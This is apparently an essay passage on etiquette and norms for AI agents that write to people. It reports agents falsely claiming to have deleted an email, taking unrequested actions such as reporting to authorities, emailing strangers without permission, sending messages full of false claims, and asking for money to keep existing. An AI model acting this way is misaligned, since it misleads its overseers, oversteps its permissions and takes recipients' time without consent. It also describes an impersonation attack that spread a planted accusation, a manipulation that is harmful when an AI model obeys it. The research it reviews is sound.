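In September 2026 a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a connected Gmail account without being asked. Katie Miller, an American podcaster, shared the screenshots on X, where her post drew over 8.2 million views. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reported that no independent evidence confirmed the email was sent. Miller also had a financial interest in xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. A disclosure listed up to $1 million of her money in the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Podcaster Katie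 Miller Vilified ChatGPT For Nine Months* (2026). She said that her posts reflected her own views.

Her shares don't make the screenshots false. The bigger problem is that they show ChatGPT's own account of what it had done, which can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for example, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents their own email and chat accounts and let 20 researchers try to make them misbehave over two weeks. One researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported success, although the message was still on the provider's server.

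In another case from the same study, a researcher posing as an agent's owner told it that a person was dangerous, and the agent passed the accusation on to its contacts. The person was fictional, but anyone with a grudge could use such an agent to spread accusations about a real one. The researchers were looking for failures and reported the striking ones, so their cases don't show how often such things happen in normal use.

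### When nobody raises the problem

An agent can also do harm by leaving a matter alone. Suppose a speaker mentions a severe nut allergy in an email about her train. The organiser's agent for speakers books the train but doesn't pass on the allergy. The organiser's catering agent never sees the email and orders a walnut cake. Both agents have completed their tasks, but the speaker eats the cake and ends up in hospital.

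In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied failures of this kind by giving the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between patients and the budget. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, which alone brought the average to $1,445.

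With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the teams did all three less often. The researchers then estimated how much of each set-up's advantage over an ordinary team remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

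| Set-up | Advantage over an ordinary team, in percentage points | Advantage left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. In the safety document, the manager stated what the system had to achieve. About 84% of the single agent's advantage disappears in the last column, so the three behaviours account for most of it. They account for hardly any of the document's effect, and the researchers infer that the document made each programmer more cautious.

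The evidence has some weaknesses. The model that read the transcripts had access to the number of patients each program had missed, which may have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The agents in the ordinary team also had no way to message one another, so a programmer who noticed a problem could not tell the manager directly. A group chat removed that obstacle but did not reliably close the gap. On a second job, a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, the gap was only three points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. The three behaviours consistently explained part of that second gap only for Opus 4.7.

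The most obvious remedy on the sepsis task, requiring any programmer with a safety concern to take it to the manager, also failed to close the gap. Making every programmer personally responsible for safety didn't close it either. A rule about reporting problems probably does little if nobody looks for them. Putting one agent in charge worked better, and a similar arrangement helped with writing consulting proposals, some for clients with shady aims such as getting round sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

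Srinivasan and colleagues note that keeping to one's assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that meddles can itself do harm. MJ Rathbun was strongly encouraged to speak up but had no sense of which matters were its concern. The programmers sometimes saw that patients would die but treated it as someone else's responsibility. So making agents generally bolder or more timid isn't enough. The organiser could instead tell her agents to take questions about money to the department's administrator, report danger to whoever can stop it, and raise an unanswered invitation only with her. She could also put one agent in charge of the whole event, including the authority to cancel the walnut cake.

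### Reporting a principal's wrongdoing

Telling the principal about wrongdoing is no use if the principal is responsible for it. Suppose the agent, while preparing the meeting's accounts, finds that the organiser has billed her funder for two speakers who never came. Should it write to the funder without her consent?

The best argument for telling the funder without the organiser's consent is that requiring consent would let wrongdoers block the report. A human bookkeeper who found those invoices could refuse to file them, resign, or tell the funder, and the organiser would have to take that risk into account. Replacing the bookkeeper with software that never tells anyone makes fraud easier. The funder, like any other recipient, also bears the loss without having chosen the agent.

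The best argument against is that even an accurate agent would mostly report innocent people. Let q be the share of tasks that involve serious wrongdoing, s the share of those that the agent reports, and f the share of innocent tasks that it reports by mistake. The chance that a report is correct is:

**qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)**

Suppose that 100 tasks in a million involve serious wrongdoing, and that the agent reports 90 of them. If it also mistakes one innocent task in a thousand for wrongdoing, it makes about 1,000 false reports, and only 8% of its reports are correct. For half of its reports to be correct, it could make that mistake in no more than one innocent task in about 11,000. The organiser may have an explanation that isn't in the files, for example that the funder had agreed to pay cancellation fees. A false report would expose her private correspondence and could lead to her losing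 the grant.

Someone in favour of reporting can answer that 8% is sometimes enough, since it would be strange for a norm to protect an innocent user's privacy at the expense of somebody's life. Horvitz's threshold for unrequested help, C / (C + B), applies here if C is the harm of a false report and B is the harm of staying silent about a real crime. If the two harms are equal, as they might be for a modest fraud, the agent should be at least 50% sure before reporting. If silence is a hundred times worse, as it might be for a planned murder, a 1% chance is enough.

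But that answer relies on the agent's estimate of the odds, and the agent's judgement is in doubt. The *Agents of Chaos* case also suggests how easily an outsider could plant the evidence. A human reviewer would help with both problems. If the reviewer dismisses 95% of the false reports and passes on 95% of the correct ones, the share of correct reports rises from 8% of all reports to 63% of those passed on.

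OpenAI already has a process for reporting threats made in ChatGPT. According to Storyboard18, automated systems flag conversations that suggest violence, people review them, and the company may alert the police if the reviewers think the danger is immediate. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a man who told ChatGPT his detailed plan to murder his ex-girlfriend and was arrested after OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He hadn't consented to the report, but this differs from an agent emailing the FBI on its own because the company makes the decision and can answer for it.

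Human review also has limits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the team reading these conversations is tiny and can't keep up. A missed warning can be catastrophic. Citing a Mother Jones investigation, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* that the person who carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months.

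How often agents report wrongdoing unprompted depends heavily on the set-up. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 would sometimes contact the press or the police in tests that combined flagrant wrongdoing, access to a computer's command line and an instruction to take initiative. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) compared models from several developers in staged cases of misconduct and found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Prompting the agent to act morally raised the rates considerably. A more complicated task lowered them, as did extra tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the agent something else to do. The last result suggests an agent with a proper internal route for its concerns would be less inclined to write to outsiders.

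In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic has since said that it wants Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting to outsiders for now, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes would be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. The company accepts that reporting severe misconduct this way could be right in principle once other options have run out.

That seems right for a personal agent that finds suspicious invoices. It should ask the organiser about them, refuse to file them if her answer makes no sense, and tell the truth if the funder later asks. If her university has given it a route to the auditors, it should use that route, since the university agreed to it in advance. Threats to life are different enough to justify a report without the user's consent, but a person should check the report first. Under these rules some frauds will go unreported,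 including some that an honest bookkeeper would have taken to the funder.

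## Whether the norms change when the sender is a machine

The hydrologist might still mind hearing from the organiser's agent even if it waits as long as a considerate colleague would, uses his title until he drops it, and never writes to his department. People care who is writing to them and how much trouble the writer took, and an agent can't change either by copying human manners.

### Thank-you emails from the AI Village

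In the AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals in public. On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could that week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page, reports that the agents sent hundreds of unrequested thank-you emails to developers and educators. (Claude wrote the summary, so details may be wrong.) The agents carefully checked that each email had gone out. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts but had only one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business.

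Another of the emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Simon Willison's *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025) reconstructs what happened from the project's logs. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the records of a code change, and within six minutes it had thanked him for four decades of work. The email used his title, named his editors and his books, and asked for nothing. It was a competent imitation of a human thank-you letter, apart from the timing. It opened "On this Christmas Day", but the timestamps show that it reached him at 5:43 a.m. on the 26th. Pike posted it online with a string of obscenities and wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry.

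Dan Abramov, another developer, told the agents that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'". Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, wrote "Stop." Both objected to the emails themselves, whereas much of Pike's anger was about what the AI industry is doing to the planet and to society. The case shows that courteous wording doesn't make an agent welcome, but we can't tell from it exactly why.

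Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. He thought the emails had wasted little time, but admitted that people had reacted worse than his team expected. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, agents now need a person's approval before they contact a stranger, and the organisers approve only messages that should be of substantial value to the recipient. They introduced this check because the agents often overestimated that value or ignored it.

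Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, describes how four Claude models spent two weeks that autumn trying to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, promoting a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and a word puzzle. Most of the emails contained false claims. The charity Heifer International turned the benefits tool down, but one agent told the others that this amounted to validation, and later emails presented Heifer as a satisfied user. Only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. Willison objects to letting agents write to strangers without a person reviewing the message, whether or not it contains errors, because he thinks a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

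### What effort tells the reader

One explanation for such reactions is that a personal message is a costly signal, meaning that readers believe it because it would be a nuisance to fake. The argument goes as follows:

1. A personal message is valuable partly as evidence of what the sender thinks or feels.
2. It is evidence because writing takes effort, which people seldom spend on someone they don't care about.
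3. An agent reduces that effort to almost nothing.
4. The same words are therefore weaker evidence when an agent may have written them.
5. The reader still has to spend time on the message, and may resent having taken it for more than it was.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, call an action that certifies a hidden fact about someone's mind a mental proof, and argue that AI weakens such proofs by making them easy. A little arithmetic shows how. Let g be the share of acquaintances who are grateful to you, a the chance that a grateful one writes to say so, and b the chance that an indifferent one does. If you get a thank-you letter, the chance that its sender is grateful is:

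**ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)**

Suppose half of people are grateful, and 60% of them write a letter, compared with 10% of those who are indifferent. Someone who writes then has an 86% chance of being grateful. If agents write for nearly everyone, so that the figures become 95% and 90%, the chance falls to 51%, and a letter is almost no evidence of gratitude. Readers will also discount letters that people wrote themselves, unless they can tell the difference.

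The best evidence for this is *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a study of a freelancing website that gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored to the jobs, but the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers. Cover letters differ from thank-you notes, but the study used employers' real choices. The experienced employers had presumably read enough letters to notice the change. Lack of such experience may be why the ordinary readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiment, who hadn't been told about AI, didn't discount what they read.

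It is less certain that people take offence at an AI message than that they see it as weak evidence of warmth. In the experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, the AI label lowered an apology's value as evidence of warmth from 0.75 to 0.50, which is neutral on their scale, so the apology no longer suggested warmth but didn't suggest coldness either. When participants in the second study explained why the sender had used AI, they mostly guessed that he needed help finding the words. Only nine of 145 explanations attributed this to a lack of regard for the other person.

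The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies with nearly 4,000 British participants, who thought that someone who used AI for a personal message was less caring, less trustworthy and lazier. They thought so even when the person had finished the message themselves, had good reasons and was open about it. These results may differ from Khadpe's because his label mentioned only help with parts of a message, while the British studies were about handing over the task, and readers seem to forgive difficulty finding words more easily than unwillingness to try.

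Time and money alone don't explain Pike's case, though. If an agent had spent a week and $10,000 of computing on his letter, he would hardly have been more touched. Flowers that the organiser pays a florist to deliver mean something because she spends her own money on them. Nobody at the AI Village had set out to thank Pike, so the email didn't express any person's gratitude. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues more generally that people read for the mind behind the words, so identical text from a model can't serve the same purpose.

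### Form letters, secretaries and approved drafts

Hardly anyone takes offence at a society's annual "Dear member, thank you for your support", because it is plainly a mass mailing. A message that took just as little effort can offend when it suggests that somebody took a personal interest. Praise for Pike's text editors, for example, usually comes from people who have used them, so a reader may assume the sender has too. One of the Village's Claude agents went further and falsely told the owner of a games channel that it had followed the channel "for years".

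A minister's secretary may draft a letter of condolence that the minister only signs, and most families are glad to have it. But a person still wrote it. Because a secretary has time for only so many letters, someone also had to decide that this family should get one. When an agent can write to every bereaved family in the country, receiving a letter no longer shows that anyone made that decision.

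If the organiser reads and approves a reminder before it goes out, she has decided that the hydrologist should hear from her, and that is nearly all he needs to know from a reminder. Martsinovich, in *It's rude to show AI output to people*, proposes a rule that would allow this, under which people may pass on AI text if they have adopted it as their own or the recipient has agreed to receive it. But the hydrologist can't tell whether the organiser read the reminder carefully or just approved it with one tap on her phone.

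A user's approval does less to make a message acceptable when it offers thanks or sympathy, since the British participants disapproved even of users who had finished such messages themselves. They minded AI far less for practical work such as schedules. Even a modest amount of AI can spoil a personal message. One participant in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), told that AI had contributed 30% of a letter of encouragement, had wanted only a few words from the sender "in their own voice". The effort argument therefore gives the hydrologist little reason to mind an agent that asks about 14 May, but more reason to mind one that consoles him on the death of a colleague.

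### A polite cadence, multiplied

Practical messages have a different problem, which is that there could be too many of them. The number a person receives depends on how many people write to them and how many messages each one sends. Etiquette limits how many each person sends, through rules such as one invitation and two reminders. Nobody needed a rule to limit the number of senders, because writing to a stranger took long enough to put most people off.

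Five organisers a month who each stop after two reminders can already send the hydrologist 15 messages. If agents made asking effortless and 200 people a month did it, he could get 600, or about 30 every working day. At a minute each, the messages would take half an hour of his day. This could happen even if every sender followed the norms and no agent malfunctioned, unlike the floods of messages that faulty agents have caused.

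The figure of 200 is invented, and invitations are unlikely to grow that much. An organiser with four slots can't invite 200 speakers, because too many might accept. Thanks, sales pitches and requests for advice don't have this limit. The AI Village's agents could write to hundreds of people because it would have caused the agents no problems if every recipient had been delighted.

An AI agent's email takes more of the recipient's attention when it is better written. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, the developer Jonas Kgomo describes an email he received in September 2026 from "Christopher", an AI agent on a platform called iLands. The agent had seen his publishing tool on a forum, criticised the way he was positioning it, and offered to write him a memo. He could have deleted a generic pitch in a second, but he had to think about this one. Kgomo points out that a relevant message may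 still be uninvited. He also couldn't tell whether it was spam, which the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus defines as unsolicited bulk email, because he couldn't know from one tailored message how many others had gone out. He adds that a handful of examples can't show how common such emails are.

An agent should therefore ask whether its message would still be reasonable if every agent with a similar reason sent one. That is hard to judge from a single inbox, and the Village's agents were bad at judging even the value of their own emails. Human approval helps even when it catches no mistakes, because it takes some of a person's time and so restores a limit on how many strangers that person can write to.

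### When the recipient has an agent too

One reply is that recipients will have their own agents. Software can read 600 messages and show the hydrologist the three that matter, and nobody has to feel guilty about wasting the software's time. M.G. Siegler already lets agents decide which of his messages need an answer. If such filters work well, most of the volume problem disappears.

But a filter has to choose on some basis, and good writing no longer distinguishes serious senders from the rest. The employers whom Cui and colleagues studied turned to workers' employment histories instead. A filter that relied on senders' track records would favour established names over a student writing to the hydrologist for the first time.

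An AI agent may also have preferences that its user never chose. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five models play a professor who could share a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. The two had the same academic rank, but one was from a Global North country and the other from a Global South country. The researchers tested every pair of countries in both orders, using more than 300,000 prompts.

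| Model | Chose the Global South, North listed first (median) | Chose the Global South, South listed first (median) | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 92% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 81% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 52% | 30% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2% | 20% | 15% |

The three large models were mostly responding to poverty. They nearly always chose people from Uganda or Rwanda, but chose people from Qatar much less often, although the study also counts Qatar as part of the Global South. The two small models favoured the North regardless of the countries' incomes. When the choice was between academic ranks, most models preferred PhD candidates, and GPT-4o chose them in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. Claude preferred tenured professors when the request was for a CV.

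The hydrologist might approve of helping a student in Uganda, who probably has fewer other ways to get the article. He would find it harder to defend a choice that depended on who came first in the list, as Llama's often did.

The experiment exaggerates the problem in one respect. In a pilot, each model received a single realistic request, and every model approved. The preferences appeared only when the models had to turn somebody down and had little information except a country or a rank. But a filter choosing which ten of 600 messages its user will read is in much the same position. People are biased too. AlDahoul and colleagues cite an experiment with real emails in which requesters with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely to receive an article than those with German names. But a popular model could apply the same bias to millions of inboxes, rather than one professor's, and a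 student rejected by one filter would do no better with the next.

### Whether disclosure repairs the breach

The email Pike received named Claude as its sender and ended with a notice that he was dealing with an AI system, but the disclosure didn't help. Disclosure didn't help Gaskell either, an agent that told a reporter it was an AI when it pitched a networking event in March 2026. According to Semafor, Gaskell had offered the same "exclusive" to other journalists, which would have got a human publicist into trouble. It first refused to say who else it had contacted, calling that confidential, but gave the names when the reporter asked for its logs.

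Disclosure corrects some misunderstandings. If the hydrologist knows that software wrote to him at twenty to midnight, he needn't picture an anxious organiser at her desk. He can also reply with just "no" without worrying about offending it. But disclosure doesn't make an unwanted message welcome, correct a false one or reduce the number of messages.

A label that only identifies the sender as an AI also leaves out who is responsible. Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario* describes self-declared agents that wrote to researchers about AI consciousness, including one that asked the philosopher Toby Ord to help pay for its continued existence. He could see that a machine was writing, but not who had started it. Kgomo wants agents to carry a verifiable statement of whose authority they are using, what it permits, and how to reach a person who can stop them. The organiser's agent could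 put this plainly, provided she does read the replies: "I'm an AI assistant arranging the programme for Dr Weber, who reads all replies. You can also ring her on this number."

Senders have a motive to leave all this out. Zhu and Molnar found that readers think less of people who admit to using AI, but readers hardly suspect it if nobody mentions it. Getting caught is presumably worse than admitting it. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people who compared the two directly viewed open use more favourably than secret use. If admitting it does a sender's reputation harm d, and discovery does the greater harm k, then concealment does less expected harm whenever the chance of discovery is below d/k. If discovery is twice as damaging, that threshold is one half, and Zhu and Molnar cite several studies in which people could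 hardly tell AI text from human writing.

Agents that act alone may face the same incentive. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published an email from an agent that said it identified itself as an AI in everything it posted. The agent complained that websites blocked it just as they would a bot that didn't disclose this. That is the agent's own account, and Schneier called the emails only "vaguely coherent", but the complaint is plausible. Disclosure is unlikely to spread if it depends on each sender's honesty. It would be more reliable if the platform added the notice, as the last line of Christopher's email suggests iLands does.

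### Customs now forming

The investor Tomasz Tunguz writes in *Is This Tomasz's Agent?* that by March 2026 he was receiving emails that began "Hi, Tomasz or Tomasz's agent." He found the greeting realistic rather than rude, and concluded that the polite thing now is to assume a machine will answer. A message addressed this way needs a request and a date that software can extract without guessing, and enough courtesy for a person who may read it.

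Some people who work with software have started to state rules for passing on AI text. One rule, from *human attention and human effort*, is to show human effort whenever you ask for human attention. Its author therefore labels AI-written text and adds his own comments. In August 2026 Willison (2026) publicised the term "meat proxy" for someone who pastes a chatbot's answer to a colleague without reading it. The remedy offered with the term was to check the answer and then write a reply in your own words.

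The AI Village lets its agents write freely to AIs outside the project and answer anyone who wrote to them first, but they need approval to start a conversation with a person. This seems sensible, since an agent doesn't resent a third reminder within the hour or need requests softened. Discretion, if anything, matters more between agents. Gaskell, for instance, disclosed its contacts to the first person who asked for the logs. The freedom to write at any time also has to stop when the messages will reach a person. If the hydrologist's agent forwards everything to his phone, the organiser's agent should write only at hours when it would write to him directly.

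These are mostly the habits of people who build or write about AI, and several come from posts telling others how to behave, so they show what some people think one should do but not yet what most people do or expect. The hydrologist may not know any of them, and he would probably find the greeting "Dear Professor or Professor's agent" puzzling.

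## How agents can learn norms that nobody states

Customs for dealing with agents are too new for most people to know, and the older norms of timing and tone differ between countries, professions and even departments, so no agent can start out knowing them all. An agent can learn them from its training text, its developer's written guidance, its user's corrections, and the reactions of the people it writes to.

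### Knowledge from text

AI researchers once expected common sense to be the hard part. In an example from 2016, a cleaning robot had to throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and writing down every such exception seemed very hard. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model can already make this distinction, so its user can tell it to behave like a human janitor. For the same reason, a model doesn't need to be taught to address an unknown professor by title.

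Text is a poorer guide to timing. The letters and emails in training data are ones that people sent, so they don't show when somebody drafted a reminder on Tuesday and followed a norm by holding it until Friday. People who write about manners online are also more likely to describe an outrage than an uneventful week of waiting. This may be one reason why the models that Rai and colleagues tested expected strangers to punish more than people did.

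Training data also goes out of date, and norms can change quickly. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority made up about 25% of the group. If hydrologists began opening emails with a greeting to the recipient's agent, the custom could spread through the field before any model had trained on an example.

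### Guidance from developers

A developer can at least state whose interests count. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) separates principals, whose instructions Claude should follow within limits, from other people, whose interests it should consider but whose instructions it need not obey. When Claude negotiates for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. If the hydrologist's email says to book him in business class, Claude should treat this as information about what he wants, not as an order. Claude should also be courteous to other people's AI agents, as long as they are courteous in return.

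This fills a gap in Horvitz's threshold for unrequested help, which counted only the user's gains and losses, by also giving weight to the hydrologist's time. But an agent can't tell from the word "considerate" how much weight to give that time, and it could defend a reminder after two days or after six as considerate.

A longer document would help only up to a point. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes, Anthropic warns that rules "fail to anticipate every situation" and prefers to rely on Claude's judgement, which should in principle cope better when norms change. But Claude needs facts to judge well, and no company can write down what one university department thinks of a reminder sent on a Sunday. In *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues that static documents such as constitutions are insufficient for this reason, and that AI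 systems need to follow the shared judgements of the groups they join.

Hadfield sets out the argument more fully with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, so people who sign one rely on outside norms and laws to fill the gaps. Those norms and laws also have gaps, which courts, colleagues and neighbours fill case by case. An agent with only the contract and the rulebook would miss what people work out as they go.

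### Corrections from the user

Anthropic also wants Claude to respect what it calls background desiderata, standards that a user might not mention even if asked about them. The organiser usually discovers hers when a draft breaks one. If she replaces the hydrologist's first name with his title, the agent learns something that was not in its training or guidance.

The agent doesn't learn how broadly the correction applies. She may want the title for him, for all professors, or for anyone she has met only once. The agent can ask, and a system with user-editable rules, such as DoubleAgents, lets her record the answer.

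Her corrections are also better evidence of her own taste than of his. She may delete "I hope you are well" because she loathes the phrase, even though no recipient would have minded it. She will also let a bad message through if she can't see what is wrong with it. This is especially likely with timing, since senders tend to underestimate how urgent an evening email seems to the recipient. An agent that learned only from her would make her mistakes more often than she does, because it writes more email.

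### Normative competence

The remaining source is the group's own behaviour. In the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and her co-authors define normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours, and adjust future actions. If the hydrologist goes quiet after a late email, a competent agent would notice the unusual silence, infer that the hour had annoyed him, and write in the morning next time.

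The definition rests on a theory of how groups keep order, which Hadfield developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast. In this theory, group members share a way of sorting actions into acceptable and punishable. Even members who aren't the victims punish offenders, by mocking them, criticising them or refusing to cooperate with them. If they do this reliably, self-interest is enough to make most people comply. A norm is therefore whatever the group would actually punish, which may differ from what its handbook prohibits, so an agent has to learn norms by observing what gets punished.

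Hadfield and her co-authors also want agents to help punish norm-breakers, for instance by refusing to do business with a firm that ignores the law. Otherwise, they argue, breaking norms will carry fewer consequences as agents take over dealings in which people would have objected. That is a reasonable worry about a distant future, but for now an agent that often misreads who has broken which norm would do more harm by enforcing norms than by leaving that to people. The agent MJ Rathbun, for example, attacked a volunteer for following his project's own policy.

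### Silly rules

Many norms have no obvious practical use, and these are the hardest to work out by reasoning. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if obeying it directly benefits somebody else, and silly if it doesn't. The paper stresses that silly rules can matter a great deal to the people who follow them.

Their example comes from ethnographers who lived with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and mending arrows. They smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun. A machine told to learn arrow-making might sensibly drop the smoking and use any feathers it found. But one man in the village used bright feathers, on unusually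 long arrows. The others mocked him, and he was the only man who didn't socialise with them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain such rules by the information they provide. In their model, a member of a group gains if bystanders punish those who break important rules at her expense, and loses by the same amount if they don't. She should therefore stay only if at least half of the others are willing to punish. She can't see that share directly, so she estimates it from the bystanders she has met:

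**estimated share = α / (α + β)**

Here α is the number who were willing to punish and β the number who weren't, and both include a starting guess.

Suppose a false rumour has led her to start as if she had already met two willing bystanders and four unwilling ones, which puts her estimate at 33% when the true share is 80%. After five encounters over important rules, she will typically have met four willing bystanders and one unwilling, so her estimate rises to 6/11, or 55%. If the group also has many silly rules, and nine in ten encounters are about those, she will have had 50 encounters in the same time. Her estimate is then 42/56, or 75%, and she can be much more confident that it is worth staying.

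The simulations, with groups of 100, gave similar results. Groups with many silly rules survived false alarms better and broke up sooner when support for the rules really had collapsed, but only if the rules were a very small burden. When showing one's willingness to punish used up 2% of what a victim stood to gain or lose, the groups with the most silly rules quickly fell apart. Hadfield says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* that such rules give people a continuing answer to the question "Are we still playing the game this way, or what?" A later paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), extends the idea to software agents that learn by trial and error.

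The simulations show that silly rules could help a group, but not that any real custom exists for this reason. Whether or not any does, an agent acting for someone can't identify norms by asking what is useful. "Dear Professor" adds no information the hydrologist needs, so an agent that kept only the useful parts of an email would cut it. An enforced greeting and one colleague's personal quirk are equally useless, and the agent can tell them apart only by whether people sanction those who leave them out.

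### What a person such as I would do

Leibo and colleagues agree that sanctions make a norm, but they have a different account of how people follow one. Hadfield's model assumes people who weigh gains and losses. Leibo and colleagues think that people mostly complete a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. On this view a person implicitly answers three questions:

1. What sort of occasion is this?
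2. Who am I on this occasion?
3. How do people like me usually behave on occasions like this one?

The theory aims to explain five features of norms. They depend on context, their content is often arbitrary, people follow them without thinking, they can change fast, and approval and disapproval keep them in place.

The second question is awkward for the organiser's agent. If it answers as the organiser, it may use the hydrologist's first name, because the two of them got on well at dinner. If it answers as her assistant, it should use his title. If it answers as a piece of software, there may be no settled pattern to complete. An instruction such as "write as my assistant would" may therefore improve its manners more than a page of rules about greetings would.

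Leibo and colleagues also distinguish how people treat strangers from how they treat friends and family. People follow norms with strangers that no individual can change alone, but what is appropriate between friends depends on their shared history, as when two people take turns paying for dinner. The hydrologist began as a stranger, and with each exchange the agent should rely more on his replies than it did before, and less on general etiquette.

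In the theory, explicit norms, which people can put into words, work through memory and attention, like instructions in a model's prompt. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, are hard to word precisely, and people learn them through repeated experience, like patterns in a model's weights. Many of the norms that agents break, such as waiting about a week, are unstated but could be stated, so an agent can write them in its notes. Implicit norms are harder for an agent to learn on the job, because its notes are made of words and its weights don't normally change between conversations. It can still save a few good examples and imitate them, but imitation has its own problems.

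### A newcomer that gets no answer

Wynn, Satija, Hadfield and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether language models can learn a norm purely from a group's behaviour. They put a weak model, Gemma 3 4B, into a debating group with two instances of the stronger GPT-5 nano. The group answered 50 hard multiple-choice questions, with three rounds of debate on each. The weak model did better when it could read the others' reasoning.

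To read it, the newcomer had to follow an unstated norm. The researchers wrote 48 such norms themselves so that the model could not recall the right one from its training. Some were about form, such as including a smiley or writing exactly three paragraphs. Others used invented words, such as starting every message with "gramblix" or replacing "therefore" with "plok". The two established members always complied. If the newcomer didn't, they answered only "No response." The newcomer mostly watched the others at first and took part more as the questions went on.

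A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues then tried four designs of a normative module, a separate component that edited each message before it went out.

| Module | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Members' conversations | Rewrites the draft to match their style |
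| Infer + Edit | Members' conversations | States the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it |
| Theory of Mind | Members' and newcomer's messages | Estimates what each member believes the norm is, then edits |
| Contrastive | Accepted and rejected messages | Looks for what differs between them, then edits |

All four helped, but unevenly. The simplest, Direct Edit, was the most reliable, with messages following the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit reached 63% on Gemma 4 31B but only 6% on the smaller Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong guess about the rule spoiled every later edit.

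The type of norm also mattered. Messages followed the norm 61% of the time when it meant inserting a symbol or phrase, 32% when it governed the whole message, and 17% when it required an exact count. Results differed even between norms that a person would find equally easy. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B learned to open with "gramblix" 62% of the time but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time.

### Copying habits along with the norm

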